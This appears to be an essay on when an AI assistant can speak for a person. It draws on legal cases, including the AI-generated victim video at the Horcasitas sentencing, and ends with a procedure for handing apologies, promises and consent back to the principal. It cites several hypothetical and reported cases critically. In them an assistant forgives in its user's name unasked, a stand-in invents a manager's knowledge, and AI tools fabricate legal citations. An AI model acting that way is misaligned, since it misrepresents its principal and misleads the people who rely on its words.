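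A federal rule entitled defendants to make a statement on their own behalf. In *Green v. United States* (1961), the government argued before the US Supreme Court that hearing the defendant's lawyer was enough, but eight of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Felix Frankfurter traced the rule to a common-law right called *allocution*. As early as 1689, a court's failure to ask the defendant whether he had anything to say was a ground for reversal. Defendants had since gained the right to a lawyer and the right to testify, but Frankfurter thought they still needed to address the judge themselves, because even the most persuasive lawyer might not be able to speak for a defendant as the defendant could, "with halting eloquence, speak for himself".

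Green lost anyway, by five votes to four. Frankfurter thought the judge might have been looking at Green when he asked the question, and that Green might have chosen to answer through his lawyer. The dissenters found this implausible, since the government had said in its own brief that the judge was addressing the lawyer. Frankfurter told trial judges to leave no doubt in future that they had personally invited the defendant to speak.

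On his reading, a defendant has a right to speak in person but no duty to do so. The defendant may let a lawyer speak instead, but a court may not accept the lawyer's speech as a substitute unless the defendant chose it.

A defendant who reads out a statement drafted by an AI system has presumably used his right to address the judge. An AI that spoke in his place would at best be like a lawyer speaking for him. The judge would also miss the defendant's pauses, restarts and wrong words, which reveal things that a fluent text conceals. This is partly why Michae Win's letters of remorse were of so little use.

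### What a signature guarantees

Lawyers must answer for documents that other people may have written. Northern Calloway sued Marvel Entertainment Group and others for using his film script without permission. The defendants produced documents that gave them the rights, and Calloway's lawyer, Ray LeFlore, then filed a new complaint alleging that they had forged Calloway's signatures. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery and ordered LeFlore's firm to pay $100,000 because nobody had investigated the claim properly. The judge later made LeFlore personally liable for half of that amount.

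Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required a lawyer to sign each filing in his own name. His signature certified that he had read it and believed, after reasonable inquiry, that it had a basis in fact and law. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), eight US Supreme Court justices held that a court could punish only the lawyer who signed, not his firm.

Justice Antonin Scalia observed that the law ordinarily assumes people can delegate their duties, and that Rule 11 departs from this assumption. The signer may not leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing he tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". Scalia called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, added that the signature also gives the court one person who can answer questions about a filing,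 perhaps years after it was written.

The rule requires signers to satisfy themselves that the document is sound, but it has never required them to write it. Junior lawyers drafted briefs for senior ones to sign long before AI systems did. A 1993 amendment made firms generally answerable alongside the signer but kept the individual signature.

Courts now apply similar reasoning to briefs that cite cases an AI system has invented. Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals* reports the first published Arizona opinion on the subject, which allows courts to sanction people who file such citations even if they meant no harm. Judge Brian Furuya wrote that accepting good intentions as a defence would "legitimize reckless indifference to the truth". The warning covers people who represent themselves, so the duty falls on whoever files the document, lawyer or not.

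Some lawyers have been slow to learn this. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes a case from June 2026 in which lawyers for an American campaign group had to correct a brief containing fake cases, and the corrected brief contained more. In *AI Doesn't Care If It's Wrong*, the accounting professors Webber and Newkirk (2026) hold the professional or business that relied on the AI responsible for such errors, not the company that developed it.

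A lawyer's signature probably matters more when an AI system wrote the draft. A partner who doubts a citation can ask the junior colleague who drafted it where she found it, and she risks her career if she made it up. An AI system may respond to the same question with another fabrication. The lawyer who signs is then the first person who can be held responsible for the citation, and he can vouch for it only if he has looked up the case.

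### Sworn statements

A sworn statement is more personal than a lawyer's signature on a brief, which vouches for research that anyone could repeat. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters she has personal knowledge of, and she must first swear or affirm that she will tell the truth. Written statements used in place of live testimony, such as affidavits supporting a motion for judgment without trial, must also rest on personal knowledge.

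Lawyers draft many affidavits, and courts accept this because the witness reads the draft, corrects it and swears to it. An AI assistant could interview Nadia, who witnessed a fight in a lobby, and draft her affidavit in the same way. But a fluent draft could fill gaps in her memory. For example, she might say a man in a dark coat threw the first punch, and then sign a draft in which the assistant wrote "a tall man in a navy overcoat" because it sounds right. If a lawyer asks her how tall he was, she has to defend a detail that came from the software.

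If the assistant swore Nadia's affidavit without asking her, she would not have sworn anything. A person who takes an oath can be prosecuted for perjury, but nobody could be prosecuted here, because software cannot commit a crime and Nadia made no statement. If the assistant had filmed the fight through her phone, the film could be evidence, but someone would normally have to vouch for where it came from.

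### A dead man's forgiveness

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing in May 2025, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). A video of an AI-generated Pelkey addressing the court came last.

His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) describes how she made the video with her husband and a friend, using Pelkey's voice from an interview he had recorded before his death. The figure first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

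The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called the message genuine. He spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that this was the longest term available, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

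Horcasitas appealed, and three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing (*State v. Horcasitas*, 30 September 2026). Because he had not objected to the video at the hearing, he had to show a fundamental error, and the judges found one. They accepted the video's real footage of Pelkey, but the artificial part presented thoughts his sister had imagined as his own. They compared it with photographs from an earlier murder case that showed a police officer's children at his grave, which had come close to being unfair but at least recorded something that had happened.

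The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey, her brother, and because the script was consistent with a statement that Pelkey had written himself and that his brother read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

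This last argument failed because the label told Lang only how the family had produced the pictures and the voice, while the figure went on to call itself "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. In the court's view, the video erased the distinction between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he did say, and "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error". The technology lawyer Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, calls this an attribution problem. Lang's own remarks are the best evidence for it. He plainly knew that he had watched an AI system's output, since he praised it as such, yet he immediately went on to credit Pelkey with forgiving his killer.

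The court's finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is less secure. It is odd for a plea for forgiveness to lengthen a sentence, and the court admitted that it could not tell from the record precisely how the video had affected Lang's decision. The video may even have helped Horcasitas. His trial lawyer told Law360, for *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, that Lang let him serve the manslaughter term at the same time as a term of more than two years for endangerment. The state had wanted the terms served consecutively, so his total sentence was shorter than the state had requested. The objection to the attribution holds either way, because a judge should not lengthen or shorten a sentence on the basis of invented forgiveness.

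### The family's view

Wales says she meant to sway the judge. She argued in an interview for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) that a family has two hours to convey a 37-year life to someone who never knew the person, and should have every opportunity to do it. She stressed that no jury saw the video and that she wrote every word herself. She also thinks the public has judged Lang unfairly by a soundbite from remarks that lasted about half an hour.

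A defender of such videos points out in Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* that courts already let relatives give them a glimpse of the life a defendant ended. On this view, an AI-generated statement is a small step from photographs and home videos. That is a fair defence of showing Pelkey's face and letting the judge hear his voice. It does not extend to the forgiveness, which was not part of the life the family wanted to show, because Pelkey could have forgiven Horcasitas only after Horcasitas shot him.

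Randall, in *Simulated Victims, Real Consequences*, objects that nobody could cross-examine the simulated victim. But Arizona does not allow cross-examination of victims' relatives who speak at sentencing either, so this objection would rule out Wales's own statement as well as her video. Unlike the simulated victim, Wales is there to answer questions. If she says she believes her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, the judge can ask her why, and she can describe her brother's faith and how he treated people who had hurt him.

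Wales will probably do something close to that. The family respects the ruling, and she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." That change is larger than it sounds, because Lang will see who is speaking, and it would be larger still if she replaced "I" with "he" in the script.

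### Who can forgive

Even an accurate script would have left a problem, because forgiving someone requires the standing to do so. In *The Sunflower* (1969), Simon Wiesenthal recalls how a dying SS man, who had helped to murder a house full of Jews, asked him, as a Jew, for forgiveness. Wiesenthal, then a prisoner in a Nazi camp, left without answering. A fellow prisoner told him afterwards that he would have had no right to forgive on behalf of people who had not authorised him to.

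Relatives of a victim differ from Wiesenthal because the killer has wronged them too. Wales can forgive Horcasitas for taking her brother from her. But at the hearing, Lang described the family as "justifiably angry" and said in the same sentence that he had heard the forgiveness. Apparently no one was offering that forgiveness, since the family was still angry and Pelkey was dead.

The prisoner's remark raises the question of whether a victim could authorise someone else to forgive. A victim who has already decided to forgive can send a messenger to say so. If Pelkey had lived for a week and dictated a message forgiving Horcasitas, his brother or a synthetic voice could have read it out, and the forgiveness would have been Pelkey's. But if forgiving means giving up resentment, as many philosophers think, no one can do it for a victim who is still resentful. Her past behaviour doesn't settle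 whether she would forgive, because someone who has forgiven every small wrong may still be unable to forgive the person who shot them.

The same limits apply to lesser wrongs. Suppose Nadia takes credit for Tom's analysis and later apologises by email. Within a minute, Tom's AI assistant replies in his name: "Thank you for saying so. It's forgotten." Tom has the standing to forgive her, but he has not read her email, and he may want to see whether she writes to the directors before he decides. He has not forgiven her, but Nadia may now think she can stop making amends. When Tom discovers the reply, he must either retract the forgiveness or go along with it. The assistant could have simply confirmed that her email had arrived.

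Forgiving a debt is easier to delegate. A library can let software waive a late fee because the waiver changes only what the borrower owes, and no one at the library needs to feel anything. A proxy can also reply "No worries" to someone who is two minutes late for a call, since that is only good manners.

### A stand-in for the manager

Managers also have to account for their decisions, usually without an oath. Suppose Nadia approves a release of the payroll add-on that her company sold to Priya. The add-on fails the next day, which is payday, and forty of Priya's employees go unpaid. Priya asks for a meeting, and Nadia sends an AI stand-in with her face, her voice and access to the project's records. The stand-in may have to do three things at the meeting, and it is not equally suited to all of them.

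The stand-in can report the facts well. It can find the time of the release, the first error and the number of failed payments in the records faster than Nadia could. The Supreme Court of Arizona, Pelkey's own state, does something comparable when it announces its decisions through AI-generated presenters, as Phoenix New Times reports. Justice Ann Timmer has ChatGPT turn the opinion into a script at an eighth-grade reading level, then revises it and sends it to her colleagues for approval. This is harmless because the justices have already decided the case and nobody expects to question the presenter. The justices also publish the full opinion alongside the video, so anyone can read their reasons.

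The stand-in can also tell Priya that Nadia accepts the blame for the failure, but only if Nadia has already decided to accept it. The same condition applies to an apology.

The stand-in fails when it is questioned. Priya asks, "Did you know that nobody had run the test?" The records show that nobody ran it, but not whether Nadia knew. If the stand-in answers that it doesn't know, Priya still needs to ask Nadia. If it produces a plausible answer in Nadia's voice, Priya gets what Lang got, which was a guess about what someone thought, delivered as though that person were speaking.

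Questioning can also change the account. Priya might mention a warning that her staff sent on Wednesday, and Nadia might remember seeing it and realise that her mistake was worse than she had believed. A stand-in could add the warning to its summary, but Nadia would not have realised how serious her mistake was. Priya, who has to decide whether to keep working with her, would not have seen her reaction.

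Nadia could sensibly have an AI system prepare a timeline, check it, and send it to Priya before the meeting. That would leave the meeting for the questions only she can answer.

### Organisations and their representatives

Organisations answer through representatives every day, often through people who had nothing to do with the events, so insisting on Nadia's presence may seem too strict. Under American civil procedure, a party to a lawsuit can question a company under oath, and the company chooses who will speak for it. The representative testifies to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, and need not have seen any of it. He prepares by reading files and talking to colleagues.

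This shows that personal knowledge is not always necessary. If Priya wants to know what the company knew about the fault, it hardly matters who tells her, as long as the company takes responsibility for the answer. An AI system that had read every log and email might serve her better than a human representative who had spent an afternoon reading the files. A court would still need a person, because the AI could not take the oath, but a client meeting doesn't require one.

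However, the company's testimony does not replace that of the people involved, so the other side may also question the engineer who wrote the code or the manager who approved it. American courts often excuse senior executives from testifying when they have no special knowledge of the dispute, but an executive who personally made the disputed decision has a much weaker claim to be excused. By the same reasoning, Nadia's company cannot send a substitute to explain why she approved the release, though it may send anyone, or perhaps even an AI proxy, to explain the fault.

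The law also requires some executives to answer personally for work that others have done. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the finance chief of a company listed in the US must certify that they have reviewed its annual report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. Large teams write these reports, and AI systems can help, but under the securities regulator's rules nobody may sign the certificate for an executive under a power of attorney. The company is liable for a false report anyway, so the purpose of the certificate is to identify a person who cannot later say he left it to others. Marshall similarly argued in *Pavelic* that holding a firm accountable is compatible with holding an individual accountable.

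An AI stand-in that reads out "I take full responsibility" for a chief executive can commit the company to paying compensation, if the board has agreed to pay. But for the executive, taking responsibility largely means facing what follows, which usually begins with questions, and an executive who sends a stand-in has avoided them.

How much this matters depends on what people want to know. A rail company can accept responsibility for a late train in an automated message because its passengers mostly want a refund. Löhr's user with the cold dinner also wanted an explanation. If the train crashes, the victims' families will want to ask the chief executive when he first saw the inspection report.

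## How much help leaves an act one's own

A chief executive who does answer the families in person may still read from a statement that someone else wrote. How much help a person can accept and still call the act her own depends on which of the speaker's jobs she hands over.

### Voicing, composing and being committed

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) names three roles in speaking. The *animator* produces the sounds, the *author* selects the sentiments and the wording, and the *principal* is the person whom the words commit. One person often fills all three roles, but Goffman points out that a simultaneous interpreter may voice a speech that somebody else wrote and that commits a politician. *Participation* (2004) illustrates the scheme with a head of state, who can be committed by words that a speechwriter composed and a press secretary reads out.

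Ghostwriting likewise separates writing the words from committing to them. If a minister reads out a ghostwritten pledge to build a hospital, the minister has made the promise, and voters will not accept the excuse that an aide chose the words. Ludwig compares a spokesperson who chooses her own wording to a ghostwriter, who often explains the principal's views better than the principal could.

Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* notes that hiring a ghostwriter is normal for politicians and business leaders but a serious offence for students. The difference makes sense because an essay is supposed to show what the student can do, whereas a speech commits a politician to a policy. Plagiarism Today's *Why is Ghostwriting not Always Considered Plagiarism?* argues that the ethics depend on what the audience expects and how much authorship matters to the piece. A letter of remorse to a judge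 is closer to the essay, since the judge reads it as evidence about the person who sent it.

Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words, and these tasks should be separated when the author is an AI system. A ghostwriter who has interviewed the minister mostly selects words. An assistant that Nadia tells to "apologise to Tom" also has to select sentiments, such as by choosing whether to say that she is ashamed or merely that she regrets the inconvenience. She can safely leave the words to it, but the sentiments become hers only if she adopts them.

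Whether the text feels like Nadia's own is a poor guide to whether the apology is hers. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that AI help can weaken a writer's sense of authorship, and *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites studies in which people's claims of authorship differed from their measured contributions. Nadia could feel that the apology doesn't sound like her and still be fully committed to it.

### What it takes to adopt a draft

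Suppose Nadia gets a notification that her AI proxy has drafted a reply to Tom's complaint about the slides. It shows the opening line and two buttons, "Send" and "Dismiss". To make the reply her own, she has to read it, be able to change it, believe and feel what it expresses, and be ready to answer for it. Tapping "Send" doesn't show whether she has met any of these conditions.

She has to read the reply, or she will not know what she is admitting. If the notification shows only the first line, she cannot have read the rest before she taps. A contract she hasn't read can still bind her, because the other party has to be able to rely on her signature, but an apology is supposed to tell Tom what she thinks.

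Choosing a different text can count as changing it. Someone buying a sympathy card cannot edit the verse, but she can put the card back and pick another. Nadia's two buttons let her refuse the draft but not correct it, so she may settle for one that is nearly right. Small corrections can matter a great deal. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), five people who use communication aids (devices that speak or display what a person types or selects) tried AI systems that suggested jokes. One participant picked a ready-made joke about a dinosaur costume and added "... or is it?", which gave the joke their usual sarcasm.

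If Nadia does not believe or feel what the reply expresses, she has apologised insincerely. But her apology can be sincere even if she had not had the thought before she saw the draft. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and types to speak, was explaining a piece of research when his AI system offered to complete the sentence. He had not planned to say what it suggested, but he accepted it because it was accurate.

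The risk is that a suggestion creates the opinion it appears to express. When a researcher in *Why So Serious?* asked one woman whether she liked pineapple on pizza, she let the system answer for her, and it compared the taste to "a funky dance party in your mouth". Asked later how well the system had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." This influence hardly matters when the subject is pizza, but if Nadia reads the suggestion "I feel terrible about this", she may agree because a decent person would feel that way, and her tap would look the same as if she had already felt it.

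Finally, she has to be ready to answer for the reply. If Tom rings and asks why she left his name off, she needs to give her own reason. A record of the tap shows that she approved the email, but it does not help her explain why she left him off.

One tap is enough to make "The review starts at ten" Nadia's own message, because she can read it at a glance and already knows it is true. One tap may also be enough for two lines of thanks, if she can see both lines. With the apology, a tap can complete the process of adopting the draft as her own, but it cannot replace that process. A better prompt could not make her sorry, though it would make her more likely to read the draft.

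### The case for generous help

None of these conditions requires a person to write any particular share of the text, which matters most to people who find writing slow or impossible. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of over 150 words a minute for ordinary speech and as little as 2 for some text-based communication aids. At those speeds, a 60-word apology takes 24 seconds to say aloud and half an hour to type. Recipients tend to value a message for the effort behind it, but nobody should have to spend half an hour typing an apology to prove that they mean it.

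AI can shorten that time. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested a system that expands heavily abbreviated text. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used it to type with their eyes 29 to 60 per cent faster than with conventional methods. In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 users of communication aids try AI-generated phrases. The users thought the phrases could save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style.

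Weinberg recorded seven months of his own conversations, trained a language model on them and used it in daily life for three months. He could accept a suggestion up to any word he chose. Of the 6,564 messages he composed, he accepted AI text in 153, or about 2 per cent, most often a single word. The longest passage he accepted was 55 words. He had removed swearing and dark humour from the training data because he wanted to decide for himself when to use them. He rated his control over his voice at 3.9 out of 5 on average. He types on an ordinary phone keyboard and designed the system himself, so someone who types with their eyes might accept far more and feel less in control.

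Some people gladly give up control for speed. Two participants in *Why So Serious?* liked the most automatic system best because it gave them a finished joke with nothing to select. Another asked it for new suggestions at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and otherwise typed their own jokes. A joke rarely works a minute late, whereas an apology can usually wait, so a preference for automatic jokes is weak evidence that people want automatic apologies.

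Knowing how much to help is harder when a person's impairment affects their understanding as well as their speech. *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) draws a parallel with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Controlled tests showed that the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. Griffiths and colleagues had ChatGPT, with no input from a user, reply to a friend's remarks about the rain and a pub crawl. The replies were pleasant but contained nothing about the person ChatGPT was supposed to be speaking for. They also gave it a profile of someone who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and warned that a carer who wrote such a profile might be guessing.

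They think AI help leaves a message the user's own when the user understands it and either consciously chooses it or helps to build it. A man with limited language who picks one of three replies that he understands has spoken for himself, even if he could not have composed any of them. If nobody is sure that he understands them, a carer should not treat his choice as a promise or as consent.

People writing in a second language usually know what they mean, so help with wording does little to make the act less their own. But they have difficulty checking the result. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* notes that a literate user can check AI-generated text, but that using AI can bypass the language skills needed to do so. A nurse who has recently moved to Britain might ask an AI for a polite apology to a patient's family and not notice that "I take full responsibility" admits more than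 she intended. She could have the draft translated back into her first language, preferably by a different system, and ask what each sentence commits her to.

Grief and shame can leave even a fluent writer without words. A man who cannot face writing to his sister may put it off until his silence hurts her more than their quarrel did, and a draft that gets him started helps them both. But unlike Weinberg, who generally knew what he wanted to say and needed a faster way to say it, he may not yet have decided what he did wrong.

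### Finding the words

For that man, finding the words may be part of facing what he did. Someone who starts from a blank page has to choose a verb. Nadia could write that she "forgot" Tom's name, "left it off" or "took it off", and her choice determines what she admits. If the assistant writes "overlooked", it makes that choice for her, in her favour. She caught the error in an earlier draft because it clashed with her memory, but she might have missed it in a smoother one.

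Griffiths and colleagues make a related argument about children who are learning to communicate through a device. These children need extra time both to enter words and to work out what they think. If AI turns their first attempt into a polished adult sentence, they may miss the chance to work out their thoughts. Adults have had more practice at this, though not necessarily when the subject is something they would rather forget.

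This is a good reason to think before asking for a draft, but it doesn't show that the thinking has to happen while writing. People also face what they have done by talking to a friend or lying awake. By the time they sit down to write, they may have only the phrasing left to work out.

It therefore matters whether the writer works out what she wants to say before she asks for help. Weinberg and colleagues distinguish planned writing, in which people already know what they want to say, from exploratory writing, in which they work it out as they type. They found that suggestions could distract during planned writing but help during exploratory writing, because the writer can pick out the phrasing that fits. That may be right for a conversation about research, but in an apology suggestions are more dangerous while the writer is still exploring, because she has no settled view to check them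 against. Nadia would do better to write one blunt sentence about what she did, however badly phrased, before asking for help.

### When to mention the help

Someone who has adopted a text does not always have to say who drafted it. Silence deceives the recipient when it leaves them with a false belief that matters to them. For example, a bride probably assumes that her husband composed his wedding vows, unless they are the traditional ones. But a second-language writer who doesn't mention that her grammar was corrected misleads nobody about anything that matters to them. Saying something false about the drafting is a lie. If Tom asks Nadia whether she wrote the apology herself, "yes" would be a lie, and so would opening a letter with "I've spent days trying to find the words" if a chatbot wrote it in seconds.

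Labelling a message as AI-assisted can also mislead people. Frisch and colleagues warn that people talking to someone who uses an AI-powered communication aid may wrongly think that the AI controls the message. This happened to Weinberg, who shows people his phone screen as he types. They sometimes mistook suggestions for his words before he had accepted them, and one friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Labelling all his messages as AI-assisted would encourage that doubt, although he wrote nearly all of them without AI text.

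The label "written with AI" also doesn't show whether the sender read the message. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. One teacher thought parents would take an AI-written message as a sign of the school's indifference if they found out. The student accepted AI wording in feedback if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in unread. Farooq and colleagues infer that a label alone hides the teacher's review, and that a statement of what the teacher checked and changed would show it. They interviewed only one student and no parents, and have not tested whether such a statement increases trust.

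It is still a sensible way to disclose help. The nurse could add, "My English isn't good enough for this, so I told an AI what I wanted to say and checked what it wrote." The family then knows whose apology it is and what the AI did. The statement has to be true, and it becomes worthless if the sender adds it automatically to every email.

The law seldom requires any of this for private messages. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This probably covers an assistant that answers Tom by itself under Nadia's name, but it does not seem to cover an email that Nadia reads and sends, because Tom is then dealing with her. Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, except when the AI only gives standard editing help, but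 Tom would not see the mark when he opened the email.

The Act does require organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception resembles the conditions for adopting a draft, because someone must read the text and answer for it. California's 2018 bot law was narrower, and targeted people who used automated accounts to deceive others to sell something or influence a vote. Neither law requires Nadia to label a condolence that she has read and sent, so whether to mention the help is mostly a matter of honesty between her and Tom.

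### Two letters to a nurse

Suppose Tom wants to write to Ruth, who nursed his father in hospital. He has put it off for a month, partly from grief and partly because he was rude to her. He asks an AI assistant for a letter thanking the nurse who looked after his father and apologising for his rudeness. It writes:

> Dear Ruth, Thank you for the care and compassion you showed my father in his final days. Your kindness meant a great deal to our family. I'm sorry if I was short with you at any point. It was a very difficult time.

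If Tom read this, agreed with it and sent it, he would have thanked Ruth. The apology is weaker, because "If I was short with you" casts doubt on something they both remember, and the last sentence adds an excuse he never asked for. Like the chat about the pub crawl, the letter contains almost nothing of the person supposed to be speaking.

Suppose the assistant asks him some questions first. What does he remember her doing? What did he say to her, and was it fair? Tom types that she put the cricket on for his father even when he was asleep, and that his father would have liked that. He shouted at her in the corridor because the morphine was late, but the pharmacy was to blame and she had already rung them twice. He doesn't want her to feel she has to reply. The assistant turns this into a letter:

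> Dear Ruth, You put the cricket on for my father even when he was asleep. He would have liked that. On his last night I shouted at you in the corridor because his morphine was late. It wasn't your fault, and you had already rung the pharmacy twice. I'm sorry. Thank you for looking after him. Please don't feel you have to reply.

The assistant put the sentences in order, but Tom supplied nearly everything in them. Griffiths and colleagues describe a speech therapist who similarly draws a story out of a child by asking how she felt that day and who is in the photograph. They doubt that a language model could match the therapist, who also points to things and writes down the child's answers. Tom needs less help than the child because he can read the result and knows what happened. A teacher in Farooq and colleagues' study likewise accepted AI wording for a message of encouragement only after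 supplying the personal information it should convey.

Questions can also steer the person answering them. "Was it fair?" invites Tom to admit that it was not, and an assistant more inclined to defend him might have asked how tired he had been. But he had to answer in his own words, and remembering the two phone calls made it harder for him to hedge with "if".

If Tom doesn't mention the AI, Ruth will also draw different conclusions from the letters. She will conclude from the one about the cricket that he remembers what she did and knows he treated her unfairly, and she will be right. The "bottom of my heart" letter might lead her to think that he had sat down and thought about her, when he had typed only one line.

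Tom still has to read the better letter before he sends it. Suppose the assistant suggests adding, "I have thought about that night every day since." The sentence is good and would move Ruth, but Tom has tried not to think about that night at all, so he deletes it.

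## How an assistant should recognise such an act and hand it back

Tom could delete that sentence because the assistant showed him the letter first. An assistant that answers email by itself has to notice, without a prompt from anyone, that its next message would apologise, promise or consent for somebody. Most messages do nothing of the kind, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be useless. A workable procedure has five steps:

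1. Work out what the message would do, whatever its wording.
2. Ask whether each act needs the principal's own feeling, choice, knowledge or standing, and whether she has already supplied it.
3. Check that she has authorised the assistant to perform or deliver the act.
4. Send the message, draft it for her approval, send a neutral holding reply, or decline.
5. Tell her what the assistant held back and why.

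An assistant should ask whether an act depends on the person's own feeling or choice before asking whether it has authority to act. An instruction such as "deal with my complaints" can authorise the assistant to give a refund, but it doesn't mean that the person feels remorse.

### Finding the act behind the wording

Searching for words such as "sorry" and "promise" produces both false alarms and misses. "Sorry, which Tom?" is not an apology, and "I promise you it was raining" is a claim about the weather. The search would miss "She'll make it right", which is a promise, "That one's on us", which accepts blame, and "Let's put it behind us", which may forgive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence from a related task, labelling what 120 tools for AI agents do from the tools' descriptions. Keyword matching gave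 exactly the same labels as human annotators for 43 per cent of the tools, and a language model did so for 72.5 per cent. Messages are probably harder to label, since tool descriptions are at least meant to explain what the tools do.

A better test is to ask what the recipient could reasonably do or claim after reading the message. The message contains a promise if Priya could later say "but you told me you would", and consent if she could publish a photograph because of it. The test also works for very short replies, but the assistant has to read the whole thread to apply it, because "yes" agrees to whatever the previous email asked for. It works for acts without words too, such as accepting a calendar invitation or putting a thumbs-up under "OK if we use your photo?"

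When the assistant is unsure how a sentence will come across, it can often reword the sentence rather than interrupt anyone. For example, "We should have it fixed by the 14th" might be taken as a promise, so the assistant could instead write "The project plan gives the 14th as a target, which isn't a guarantee."

### What is missing, and what to do about it

The assistant then looks for signs that Nadia has supplied whatever the act needs. Sometimes this is easy to check. She cannot offer condolences for a death she hasn't heard about, and her inbox may show that she has not opened the email announcing it. She may have made a choice in advance, for example by letting the assistant offer colleagues any weekday at least a week away. If only a choice is missing, a short question may be enough, but a yes-or-no question will not do when she has to recall what happened or decide whether she is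 sorry.

The assistant should judge its authority by what Nadia has told it, not by what outsiders would assume, because a client may be entitled to rely on an answer she never authorised.

If nothing is missing, the assistant sends the message. If Nadia has to adopt the words, it should prepare a draft with a gap for her reasons instead of inventing plausible ones. "I left your name off because [your reason]" is a better draft than "I left your name off by mistake", since she can't approve the first without thinking. A holding reply is useful when the other person would otherwise be left wondering, but it's hardly worth sending if Nadia will be back in ten minutes. The assistant should decline when her approval couldn't make the act valid. For instance, it can't swear her affidavit, and she can't authorise it to forgive someone for what they did to Tom.

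### One email with four requests

Suppose this arrives while Nadia is on a flight that lands at two:

> Hi Nadia, The payroll add-on failed again on Friday and I spent the weekend paying people by hand. When will it be fixed? I'd like my $500 back, and I think you owe me an apology, because you told me it had been tested. On a happier note, can we put the photo of you and Tom from the training day on our website? Priya

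Nadia's assistant may accept meetings, spend up to $200 on purchases, and tell clients what is in the project plan.

| Request | What agreeing would do | What is missing | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for the fix | Promise | Authority to guarantee dates | Give the target date, labelled as a target |
| $500 back | Commit the company to pay | Authority, since the $200 limit covers purchases | Ask Nadia, or whoever handles refunds |
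| An apology | Accept blame and express regret | Nadia's account of what she knew, and her regret | Leave it to her |
| The photograph | Consent to publication | Nadia's choice and Tom's choice | Ask each of them |

Priya asks for the refund and the apology in the same sentence, but the assistant should treat them differently. The company could authorise it to pay such refunds, but could not authorise it to decide that Nadia is sorry. By asking for an apology, Priya is also accusing Nadia. The assistant may be able to find the email in which Nadia said the add-on had been tested, but sending it to Priya would start Nadia's defence for her.

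If the plan gives no date yet, the assistant could reply:

> This is Nadia's AI assistant. Nadia is travelling and hasn't seen your email. I've marked it for her to read when she lands at two, and noted your points about the fix, the refund, the apology and the photograph. This message doesn't answer any of them either way. If anyone is still waiting to be paid, our support desk is open now at the number below.

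Several stock phrases would spoil this reply. "We apologise for the inconvenience" is an apology. "Nadia is looking into it" is false while she is flying, and "she'll be in touch shortly" makes a promise she may not have authorised. "Unfortunately Nadia can't comment" sounds as though she has considered the matter and refused. Even "she would prefer to answer you personally" states a preference she may not have.

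A holding reply is neutral only if waiting does no harm. If Priya's new website goes live at noon, an answer at two has the same effect as a refusal. The assistant therefore has to look for deadlines, and if Priya would lose something by waiting, it should try to reach Nadia by phone or find a colleague with the authority to answer.

It also leaves a note for Nadia:

> Priya emailed at 9:10 with four requests. I sent the holding reply below and answered none of them. The plan has no date yet for the fix, and I may not guarantee one. She wants a $500 refund, but my limit covers only purchases. She also wants an apology because she says you told her the add-on had been tested. Your email of 3 March does say that, but I haven't drafted an apology because I don't know what you knew at the time. Finally, are you happy for her to publish the photograph? I'll ask Tom separately.

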